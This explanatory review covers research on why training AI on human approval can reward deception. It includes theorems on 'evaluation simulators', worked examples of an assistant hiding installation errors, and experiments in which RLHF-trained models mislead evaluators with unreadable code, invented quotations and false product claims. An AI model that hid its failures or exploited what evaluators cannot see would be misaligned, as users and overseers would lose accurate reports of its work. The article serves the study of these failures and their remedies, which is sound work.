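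This works only if small changes in the predictor's state represent small changes in the world. A predictor might store something like a list of sentences, and inserting "not" into a sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning. A direct translator for that predictor would constantly have to change its answers sharply in response to small changes in state, so it could be penalized more than the simulator. The world is sometimes discontinuous too. A slight change in a ball's momentum can determine whether it rolls over a bump, and so where it is a few seconds later.

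Developers could also train many reporters and trust an answer only when the reporters agree. But the reporters could all be wrong in the same way, like a panel of raters misled by the same convincing cue. As the Alignment Research Center points out, agreement can help only if some of the reporters are already direct translators.

The Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that works however the predictor reasons, so it rejected a proposal once it could describe a single plausible system in which it would fail. It didn't estimate how common such systems would be, so these counterexamples don't show that the proposals would usually fail. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a method meeting this standard exists at perhaps 50%.

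### Proofs about learning from an evaluator

The 2021 argument depends on a story about how predictors and people might reason. Friedl and colleagues restate the problem using causal influence diagrams, which they also use to define hidden variables, and prove several theorems about it. In their example, an AI learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct.

The diagram has a node Y for whether the code is correct, D for the AI's answer, E for the evaluator's verdict and U for the score. The evaluator can be the engineer or any other marking mechanism. Arrows run from D and E to U, and the score is 1 if the answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs from Y to U, so the truth can affect the score only through the evaluator. The engineer can observe Y when the code is simple, but Y is hidden when the code contains subtle failures, and the engineer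 has to guess.

Moving from simple code to subtle code is a distributional shift, a change in the probabilities that govern some of the variables. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that assigns a policy, or way of answering, to every possible shift. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy for each one achieves the highest possible expected score.

Theorem 4.1 is the result that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a capable AI with conclusive evidence. Its proof uses earlier work by two of the authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They showed that an agent which scores nearly as well as possible under every shift must have a nearly correct causal model of its environment. Let δ be an upper limit on the expected score that the agent gives up compared with the best policy. The errors in its probabilities are then at most Cδ, for some constant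 C. If the evidence is conclusive, the correct probability of the true value is 1, so the agent's own probability for it is at least

1 − Cδ.

Once Cδ is below one half, the true value is the agent's best guess, so an answer is honest exactly when it is true.

Friedl and colleagues point out that scoring answers against the truth would reward honesty even when the evidence is inconclusive. Similarly, if an infallible video review later checks every call a referee makes, the referee does best by always making the call most likely to be right, even though some calls will be wrong.

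Theorem 5.1 concerns an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable if the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable true value, given what the AI observes:

argmax_y Pr(E = y | observations) ≠ argmax_y Pr(Y = y | observations),

where argmax_y means the value of y with the highest probability.

For example, suppose that an AI sees signs of a bug and gives a 95% probability that the code is incorrect. The engineer always passes correct code and misses this kind of bug 60% of the time. The probability that the engineer will say "correct" is

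0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62.

The AI can therefore expect a score of 0.62 for answering "correct" and 0.38 for answering "incorrect", although it thinks the code is almost certainly incorrect. If the engineer missed the bug only 40% of the time, the expected score for "correct" would fall to 0.43 and the honest answer would score better. Under this score, the dishonest answer does better only when the evaluator misses this kind of bug more than about 47% of the time.

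By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Such an agent is an "evaluation simulator", the paper's term for a human simulator whose evaluator need not be human. It gives the highest-scoring answer, which is the evaluator's most probable verdict. Where the learnable mistakes occur, that answer differs from the best guess implied by the agent's accurate model of the world, so the agent is dishonest on those questions. On all other questions its answer is also the honest one, so an overseer who tested it only on those would find nothing wrong.

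Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make one on some other distribution. Friedl and colleagues compare giving a point for the most probable value of Y with giving a point for matching the evaluator. The two scoring rules have the same best answers throughout training. An agent that matches the evaluator as well as possible on every distribution, including those outside training, therefore has a perfect training record. If the training strategy might return any agent with a perfect record, it might return this one, which will then pass the subtle failures that the engineer would pass.

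The condition that the evaluator "never makes a mistake" allows random slips, because the proof requires only that the evaluator's most probable verdict always match the most probable true value in training. Cleaning up the labels cannot avoid the theorem's conclusion, because the theorem already assumes that the labels are good enough.

A proper scoring rule would not solve this problem either, because it gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only when the forecast will be scored. After training, the AI's answers are not scored, so they depend on how the habits it learned in training carry over.

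### What the impossibility result leaves open

The theorems assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question unambiguously names one of them. They also assume that the AI is never wrong about what it directly observes. These assumptions mostly make the developers' task easier, so the problem can arise even without misunderstandings between people and machines.

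Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 require two further conditions. First, the best policy must change when the probabilities in the environment change, since otherwise an agent could score well without learning about its environment. Second, the AI's answers must affect its score only directly, not by changing anything else the score depends on. The second condition fits a reporter that only answers questions, but it excludes a system whose actions change what the evaluator sees.

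Theorem 5.2 depends most on the assumption that the training strategy is "indifferent" between robustly capable agents. Friedl and colleagues use "indifferent" to mean that, for all the developers know, training could return any of these agents. This assumption already contains much of the conclusion. Once the proof has shown that an evaluation simulator can have a perfect record in training, the assumption implies that training might produce one. It also implies that training might produce an honest agent, since an honest agent has a perfect record too.

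The theorem therefore gives no probability that training will produce a simulator. It would hold whether training produced one once in a million attempts or nearly every time. The "impossibility" in the paper's title means that no strategy of this kind can guarantee an honest agent. A developer could still have good reason to expect an honest agent 99.9% of the time without contradicting the proof.

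The abstract describes the result more broadly, as covering every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. That is too broad if it includes all ordinary training. A method that scores only behaviour can still favour one of two agents that behave identically in training, because gradient descent reaches some solutions more easily than others. If developers knew that their method favoured honest agents, their strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. The penalties on complexity and computing time were attempts to make training favour honest agents.

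### Whether training seeks the highest score

Theorem 5.1 is about agents that get the best possible score, but some researchers doubt that training produces such agents. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning (training with rewards) do not generally aim at reward. Reward instead strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded behaviour. An agent rewarded for picking up trash develops subroutines for recognizing trash, seeking it out and putting it away, but need not develop the goal of getting reward.

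The same reasoning applies to a reporter. Suppose that early in training it happens to acquire a rough circuit that runs from the predictor's representation of the diamond to the word "yes". The circuit usually gives the right answer, so training strengthens it. Once the circuit answers almost every question correctly, little error remains to push the reporter towards another method, even one that would score slightly higher. On this view, a reporter could become honest from rewards that are only mostly correct, and having the highest score is not enough to make the simulator the default outcome.

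This is a good reason not to treat the best-scoring agent as a forecast of what training will produce. But the 100 misleading labels out of 100,000 may still have a disproportionate influence. Suppose the reporter is a direct translator that always gives 99% probability to the true answer. Developers train it with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule whose loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label. The loss is about 0.01 on each ordinary case and 4.6 on each misleading one, so the misleading cases make up 0.1% of the data but 31% of the total loss. If the reporter raises its confidence to 99.9%, the best it can do without treating the misleading cases differently, their share rises to 87%. As the direct translator improves, more of the remaining training pressure comes from people's mistakes. Whether that pressure turns it into a simulator depends on how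 long training continues and how easily the reporter can learn to recognize the misleading cases.

An AI also doesn't need to have reward as its goal to become a simulator. Training could gradually build circuits that work out what a person would conclude, just as it could build a direct translator's circuits, which read off the diamond's location. Both give the same answers on easy questions, so any reward that would strengthen one would strengthen the other. The essay's account of training therefore removes one reason to expect a simulator but doesn't give a reason to expect a direct translator.

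People can search for a high score even if the training algorithm does not. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts the essay's main claims as true and important, but its title identifies reward as the target of the people who design the training. Developers who try several methods and keep the one with the best results are selecting for the score. If the score is agreement with human labels, and the labels contain learnable mistakes, developers will tend to keep systems that have learned those mistakes.

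A more hopeful form of the objection is that a system that learns to be honest will stay honest. Developers could start with a simple predictor, whose knowledge is easy to translate, and then train a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors, penalizing each reporter for differing from the one before. Slightly adjusting a direct translator should incur a smaller penalty than replacing it with a simulator. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to such proposals and noted that they resemble a common view among machine-learning researchers that systems trained to be honest early will stay honest.

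Its counterexample is a predictor that learns a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a predictor could track every cell or could track gliders, patterns that travel across the grid. There may be no gradual path between these methods. Even if the predictor gave the new method very little weight at first, a direct translator would need a complete set of new rules to interpret it. Adding a human simulator for that part alone could be simpler. The resulting reporter would translate whatever the predictor represents in the old way and simulate people for the rest, so its honesty would depend on how the predictor stored the relevant fact.

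None of these arguments settles which reporter gradient descent would produce. Researchers can study that question empirically by planting knowledge in a model and checking what the model reports.

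## Why scoring by what the overseer sees rewards hiding evidence

The part of the SmartVault that chooses actions, unlike a reporter, can cause people to make mistakes, for example by tampering with the camera. Scoring that part on how the footage looks can therefore reward tampering.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the AI can change the evidence in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the AI learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Earlier theory assumed that people see everything relevant. Lang and colleagues change only that assumption. In their model, the AI sees the full state of the world, while people see only part of it, such as a camera image or a log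 file.

In an early case from 2017, people gave feedback on a simulated robot hand that was learning to grab a ball. They watched from a single angle, so they could not tell whether the hand had grabbed the ball or had only moved between the ball and the camera.

### What the training maximizes

Let s stand for everything that happens during one attempt at a task. Its return, G(s), is what the attempt is worth to the person, added up from start to finish. A policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions, and its true value is the average return that it produces:

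J(π) = E[G(s)], where s comes from following π.

The person can't see s, only the observations O(s), such as the log that the attempt leaves behind. Several different attempts may leave the same log, so the person has to judge how likely each of them is. Let B(s′ | O(s)) be the probability that they give to s′ after seeing the observations from s. They rate the attempt by the return that they expect given this belief:

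G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over every possible s′.

The average of these ratings, J_obs(π) = E[G_obs(s)], measures how good the policy's results look to someone who sees only the observations, while J measures how good they actually are.

The training data contain neither number, only people's choices between pairs of attempts. Lang and colleagues assume that people usually choose the attempt that looks better, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. The probability of choosing attempt s over attempt t is

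1 / (1 + exp(−β[G_obs(s) − G_obs(t)])),

where β measures how consistently the person chooses the better-looking one. With enough choices, one can work backwards from these probabilities to the differences in G_obs. Standard RLHF in effect does this, but it treats the results as differences in G, because it has no way to represent that the person saw only part of what happened. It therefore favours the policy with the highest J_obs. The same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular alternative that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

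The person in this model knows that the evidence is incomplete, allows for bad explanations as well as good ones, and cares about what really happened. Lang and colleagues consider this an optimistic picture of human raters and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as in the model.

### A failed installation with a blank log

The main example is an AI assistant that installs software while the user reads the log. The assistant can add an instruction to its command to discard error messages. A successful installation still leaves a confirmation in the log, but a failed one leaves nothing. A blank log therefore means either that the assistant did nothing or that it tried, failed and hid the error.

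Suppose a user who sees a blank log thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. A hidden failure is slightly worse for the user than a visible one, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to someone reading the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful installation | A confirmation | 6 | 6 |
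| Visible failure | An error message | −5 | −5 |
| Hidden failure | Nothing | −6 | −1.2 |
| No attempt | Nothing | 0 | −1.2 |

The user values the blank log at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2, whichever of the two explanations is correct. If installation succeeds half the time, the assistant's three possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | How it looks (J_obs) | What it is worth (J) |
|---|---|---|
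| Try, and hide any errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 2.4 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0 |
| Try, and show any errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | −1.2 | 0 |

Training on the user's ratings favours an assistant that hides its errors, even though the user would be better off with one that shows them.

A more suspicious user might not help. If the user assigns probability p to a blank log hiding a failure, they value the log at −6p. Hiding a failure then looks better than showing it whenever −6p is greater than −5, which means p is below 5/6, or about 83%. A user can therefore think a blank log probably conceals a failure and still reward the assistant for hiding one. This threshold doesn't depend on the success rate, because the two policies differ only when the installation fails.

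In Lang and colleagues' general formula, a visible failure carries a penalty of 5 and hiding it adds a further penalty of r. Hiding the failure scores better whenever the user's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 20% when r = 20. A larger r lowers this threshold, so users who strongly dislike concealment need less suspicion to deter it.

A user who knew the assistant's policy would not have this problem. If the assistant always tries and always hides its errors, every blank log conceals a failure, so this user would value a blank log at −6 and rate the policy accurately. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J whenever the person knows the policy and reasons perfectly. In practice, the policy changes during training, and a person who reads only the logs can't see that the meaning of a blank log has changed.

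### Overestimation and underestimation

Lang and colleagues measure how far a person's rating of an attempt is from its true value, and in which direction:

overestimation error E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The user overestimates a hidden failure by 4.8, since it looks like −1.2 but is worth −6, and underestimates an assistant that does nothing by 1.2. At least one of the two errors is always zero, so G_obs(s) − G(s) is always E⁺(s) − E⁻(s). Write Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ for the average errors when the AI follows a given policy. Then

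J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

There are therefore two ways a policy can look better than another without being better, and Lang and colleagues name the harmful form of each. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it makes people overestimate its value more and looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if it makes people underestimate its value less but its true value is lower. Neither definition requires intent, so an assistant that hides errors because training happened to strengthen that habit meets the definition of deceptive inflation.

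Their main theorem compares a policy π*, which has the highest possible J, with a policy π_obs, which has the highest possible J_obs. They prove that if neither policy is best on both measures, and the same state of the world always produces the same observation, then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with π*.

The proof writes out the equation above for each policy, subtracts one from the other and rearranges:

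[J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)] = [Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)].

Both brackets on the left are positive, because π_obs looks better than π* but is worth less. At least one bracket on the right must therefore be positive too. If the Ē⁺ bracket is positive, people overestimate π_obs more than π*. Since π_obs also looks better, this is deceptive inflation. If the Ē⁻ bracket is positive, people underestimate π_obs less than π*. Since π_obs is also worth less, this is overjustification.

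In the installation example, the left side is (2.4 − 0.5) + (0.5 − 0) = 2.4. The right side is (2.4 − 0) + (0 − 0), which is also 2.4, so the whole gap comes from overestimation.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. If a policy looks better than the best one but is worse, its appearance must have improved relative to its real value. The theorem doesn't establish how large the gap will be or how often real training produces one. It describes the policies with the highest scores, and training may not find them. The same doubt applies to the theorem about learnable mistakes.

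Overestimation does not by itself prove that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which people overestimate the best available policy, and another in which they underestimate a suboptimal one. An overseer who learned that people were overestimating a policy would still have to find out whether a better one existed.

### Paying to look good

Deceptive inflation is the more obvious danger, but a system can also waste effort on proving that it has done well. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan what to do next. If the student describes last week's work for the whole hour, the adviser learns more about it, but they have no time left to plan.

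The installation example can produce overjustification too. Suppose the installation succeeds only 30% of the time. Trying it and showing any errors is now worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (−5) = −1.7, so the assistant ought to do nothing. Now suppose this user is very suspicious and thinks a blank log is 90% likely to conceal a failure. Judged by what the user sees, doing nothing is worth −5.4, trying and hiding any errors is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (−5.4), or about −2.0, and trying and showing them is still worth −1.7. The trained assistant will attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to this user than a blank log.

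If this user were less suspicious, the assistant would hide its failures instead. It would never learn to do nothing, whatever the user believed, because trying and hiding errors always looks better. An assistant that does nothing always leaves a blank log, while one that tries and hides its errors leaves a blank log at worst and a confirmation at best.

Silence has the opposite meaning in an example from Lang and colleagues, where the assistant has to install NumPy, a mathematics package. By default the installer prints only errors, so a successful installation produces no message. The assistant can ask for a long confirmation, but the user would rather not read it. In the example, a success without the confirmation is worth 5 and a failure −1. Suppose the confirmation lowers the value to the user by 1, and the installation succeeds half the time.

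| Policy | True value | How it looks if the user thinks silence is 90% likely to mean success | How it looks if the user thinks it 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with a long confirmation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Don't install | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

A user who trusts the assistant rewards it for not installing NumPy at all, because no output already looks like success and an attempt might produce an error. A user whose trust is below 30% instead rewards it for printing the long confirmation. The user would want the assistant to install NumPy quietly, but that doesn't look best at any trust level.

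Lang and colleagues tested these predictions by running the training on choices from a simulated person, with a range of beliefs and penalties. In the first example the assistant's behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicted, and in the NumPy example it matched the predictions in all but four cases. These simulations confirm the calculations, but they don't show how real people rate.

In another example, some attempts start badly for reasons outside the AI's control. Depending on the values involved, the policy with the highest J_obs may hide a bad start or give up some real value to reveal a good one.

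Lang and colleagues prove that sometimes no way of rating avoids this problem. To put their proof in terms of a repair shop, suppose that a successful careful repair looks identical to a cosmetic one, but careful repairs occasionally go wrong and leave the item visibly broken. If people rate items that look repaired above items that look broken, the cosmetic repair gets a higher average rating than the careful one because it never leaves an item looking broken. If they rate items that look broken higher, the shop does best by leaving everything broken. The careful repair never gets the highest average rating. To reward it, people would need further evidence that distinguishes the two repairs.

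In Lang and colleagues' model, the AI can change what people see only by changing the state of the world. This leaves out an important way to influence people, which is to tell them something false, such as that an investment has gone up when it has gone down. The experiments on language models mostly concern this missing case, since the evidence people judge in them includes the AI's own words.

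### Testing approval against known answers

When an answer is simply right or wrong, the earlier equation becomes easy to measure. Give each answer that people approve a value of 1 in appearance, and each right answer a true value of 1. Then J_obs is the approval rate, J is the share of right answers, and

approval rate − accuracy = share of answers wrongly approved − share wrongly rejected.

To test the mechanism, researchers need to know which answers are right or vary what the evaluators can see. General reports of deceptive models often include neither. Instructing a model to mislead people, or deliberately training it to write flawed code, can show what such a model is capable of, but not whether training for approval would have made it misleading.

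Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). The models had about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even for 2024. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write programs.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model against a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another against a reward model based on people's general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they first observed that people checking programs wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. True correctness had a correlation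 of only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
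|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first of these settings, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. In programming, approval and the evaluators' error rate rose by almost the same amount. Because the models' accuracy was roughly constant, nearly all of the extra errors must have been wrong programs that the evaluators approved.

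The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort does not explain their mistakes. The wrong programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

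Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than RLHF itself.

A detector that picked out a deliberately sabotaged model's bad programs almost perfectly did little better than chance on a model trained with RLHF. Deliberately deceptive models may therefore be poor substitutes for models that become misleading by accident during training.

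### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) challenges the reading results. The researchers had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that the trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They found in the code that the reward model was never given the passage, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded. The answering model received only the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. Using GPT-4o to check, they found that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from that text.

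Chandna and colleagues then re-ran one of the three settings, the reading task with general preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it ended at about 50%. When they kept the new model but again removed most of the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they still did not see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell.

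Wen and colleagues' reply appears in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argue that people with limited time can't check long documents either, so a reward model without the passage is a realistic stand-in for them. They also point out that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, even if the largest AI companies have the resources to avoid this.

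Limited time is a reasonable argument for withholding the passage from the reward model, but not from the model that answers, because a developer who wanted right answers would be unlikely to withhold it there. A model that can't know the answer can learn little except how to sound right. The original reading experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

In the original setup, the scorer could not see the passage, and training made the arguments more persuasive without making the answers more accurate. When the scorer and the model could both see the passage, training made the answers more accurate. This fits the theory that the problem comes from what the scorer can't see. But Chandna and colleagues changed what both models saw at once, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the improvement came from the scorer seeing the passage or from the answering model seeing it.

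They also did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, who did have the passage in the original study. The bugs may explain why the model learned to persuade, but the evaluators still approved many more wrong answers than before. The same criticism applies less strongly to the programming results. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming effect.

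### A shop assistant that knows what the customer can't see

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a task much closer to Lang and colleagues' model. An AI assistant in a simulated shop has a table of product features. The customer, who can see only the price, asks for a particular feature. In one version of each scenario, the table shows that the cheapest product has the feature, in another that it doesn't, and in a third the table omits the feature. There were 1,200 scenarios of each kind.

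The title takes the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Liang and colleagues compared small language models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. The results for Llama-3-8b show how often the assistant claimed the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
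|---|---|---|
| The feature is present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature is absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In an equal mix of the three cases, the assistant's table supported about 73% of its positive claims before training and about 39% afterwards. A customer who heard "yes" after training had much less reason to believe it but couldn't know that, because a false "yes" looks the same as a true one.

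Liang and colleagues also tested whether the assistant had become confused or had stopped reporting what it believed. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the product and used the probability of its answer as a measure of belief. RLHF changed the assistant's claims much more than its apparent beliefs, and positive claims increased especially for features it thought the product probably lacked. In the report's terms, the assistant had become less honest as well as less truthful.

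Liang and colleagues also found that RLHF made *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, more frequent and more harmful. For example, an adviser might mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risks. An overseer who checked each of the adviser's statements separately would find no false ones.

This is stronger evidence than the reading experiment, since the assistant had the relevant information in two of the three versions and often contradicted it. But the models were small, and comparing one model before and after training can't show how much of the change came from the customer's inability to see the table. Researchers could measure this by also training a matching model on ratings from customers who could see the table.

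### How much approval rewards good work

Good results usually look good too, so training for approval also rewards much of what people really want. One speaker in the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* uses this point to argue that such training need not end in catastrophe. RLHF reinforces both doing what looks good and doing what is good, so the AI should end up trying, at least in part, to do what is good. That would count against extreme plans such as seizing control of the sensors.

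Suppose the assistant in the installation example improves, so that it installs software successfully 90% of the time rather than 50%. If it hides its errors, its apparent value rises from 2.4 to 5.28 and its true value from 0 to 4.8. The user is far better off with this assistant than with one that shows its errors but fails half the time, which is worth 0.5. Hiding errors adds only 0.38 to the assistant's apparent value at a 90% success rate, down from 1.9 at 50%. Most of the reward is for real improvement, though the assistant still gets some reward for hiding its remaining failures.

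The experiments contain the same mixture. The shop assistant became more reliable about features its products had, and Chandna and colleagues' model became much more accurate when the full passage was available. Lang and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the difference between the policy that looks best and the policy that is best, is consistent with both results because it allows J to rise during training.

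The other speaker in the dialogue replies that ratings can be slightly wrong everywhere without doing much harm, but that in some kinds of situation they are very far from what people want. A high average score gives little information about those situations. For example, the shop assistant's 97.8% doesn't predict how it will answer questions about features the product lacks, because it habitually says "yes", which is correct only when the product has the feature.

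Training can also make the remaining failures harder to find. The dialogue calls this adverse selection, because ratings discourage the misrepresentations that people catch and reinforce the ones they miss. Suppose an assistant misreports its results in 10% of attempts, and people catch four out of five of these. If training eliminates the ones that people catch, the rate falls to 2%. But people now catch none of the remaining misreports, so the assistant's record looks perfect, and it will still look perfect if the reward for undetected misreports makes them more common.

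One way to avoid this might be to have people rate a fixed set of outcomes in advance, so that the AI never learns from their reactions to its own work. The speaker who suggests this also points out that someone still has to train a reward model on those ratings, and the AI can then learn to exploit that model's mistakes instead.

Chandna and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say it has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They distinguish user feedback from the paid annotators' feedback used in standard RLHF. Users often react before they can tell whether an answer is true, as customers do when they rate a shop assistant before the product arrives. Annotators can take longer and use better tools, so the reward for concealment depends on how much they actually check.

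## Proposals for training AI toward the true value

Annotators with more time and better tools catch more mistakes, but they still score an answer by what they believe when they read it. The most direct remedy is to wait to score the answer until the true value is known. Developers can score a rain forecast the next day, and a shop can ask for a rating after the customer has used the product.

### Waiting for the outcome

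*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where only the assistant can see the table of product features. The customer can buy one of three products or none. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature is worth −1. A suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough is worth 0.8.

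Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. The assistant claims that the cheapest one does, and the customer is 90% sure that this is true. To the customer, the purchase then looks worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the assistant had told the truth, the customer would have bought nothing, which is worth 0. The false claim therefore gets a higher rating than the truth at the end of the conversation (0.8 against 0) but a lower one after delivery (−1 against 0).

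If the customer rates the advice at the end of the conversation, the rating reflects the value they expect from following it, which depends on beliefs the assistant has just influenced. A rating given after delivery reflects the value they get, which depends on what the television can do. The assistant's words still affect what the customer buys, but no longer affect how good the purchase turns out to be.

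Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes of advice in RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), because letting people suffer the results of bad advice to collect ratings would be slow and sometimes unethical. A large language model played the customer, chose a product, received a simulated outcome and then compared the assistants' service. Satisfaction rose during training whether the ratings came before or after the outcome, but the true value of the advice rose only when they came after, and fell below zero when they came before.

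Two hundred people then tried the resulting assistants in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the assistant once after deciding what to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
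| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who had only those could not have known that one assistant was giving much worse advice. The effect also carried over somewhat to other tasks. Both assistants had trained only on shopping, but on a set of tests for made-up facts, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

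This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, though it comes from only ten scenarios, and having 200 participants doesn't make up for that. A bigger problem is that feedback, even when delayed, requires somebody to know the outcome. In the shop, the outcome was in the table. But if a thief replaces the diamond with a fake that nobody ever tests, waiting a year reveals no more than waiting a day. A simulation could reveal the theft only if the simulating model worked out that the plan removes the diamond and then reported this, which is what developers wanted the reporter to do.

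Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulation are tolerable because they don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant has no incentive to distort its answers to exploit the user's expectations. This does remove that incentive, but an assistant can still learn a mistake that the simulation makes consistently. If the simulation always treats a good fake diamond as real, hindsight ratings will reward plans that leave a good fake.

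Some outcomes also stay hidden because of the advice. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant that talked them out of buying a suitable product could keep its good rating.

### Checking a random few

Opening the vault after every plan may cost too much, but the owner could open it after a few plans chosen at random. Lang and colleagues mention this kind of mixture, with a few expensive evaluations based on full information and many cheap ones based on partial information. Simple arithmetic shows how much weight the expensive evaluations need.

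Suppose the AI answers a yes-or-no question and thinks that the human's answer is wrong with probability p. The developer audits a random share q of all answers and gives w points for each audited answer that matches the true value. Every other answer earns one point if it matches the human's. The AI can't tell which answers the developer will audit. Its expected scores are

repeating the human's answer: q·w·(1 − p) + (1 − q)

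contradicting the human: q·w·p.

So the AI gains by contradicting the human only if

q·w·(2p − 1) > 1 − q.

With p = 0.9 and q = 5%, this becomes 0.04w > 0.95, so w must exceed 23.75. The required weight rises quickly as audits become rarer or the AI becomes less sure.

| Share of answers audited | Weight needed if the AI is 60% sure the human is wrong | 90% sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 495 | 123.75 | 99 |
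| 5% | 95 | 23.75 | 19 |
| 20% | 20 | 5 | 4 |

If audited answers had the same weight as the rest (w = 1), the developer would have to audit more than 1/(2p) of all answers, or about 56% when p = 0.9. Adding a few audits to ordinary training therefore does not change the best answer unless the audits are weighted heavily.

The developer could instead give unaudited answers no score. The right-hand side of the condition is then zero, so any p above 0.5 is enough, however rare the audits. This leaves less feedback for training. At a 5% audit rate, only 50,000 of a million answers get a score, and the developer discards 950,000 human labels that may mostly be right.

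An AI that reports probabilities will blend the two targets. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the diamond is there, and it is certain that the human will say "yes". Under the Brier loss, its best report is

(0.2·q·w + 1 − q) / (q·w + 1 − q).

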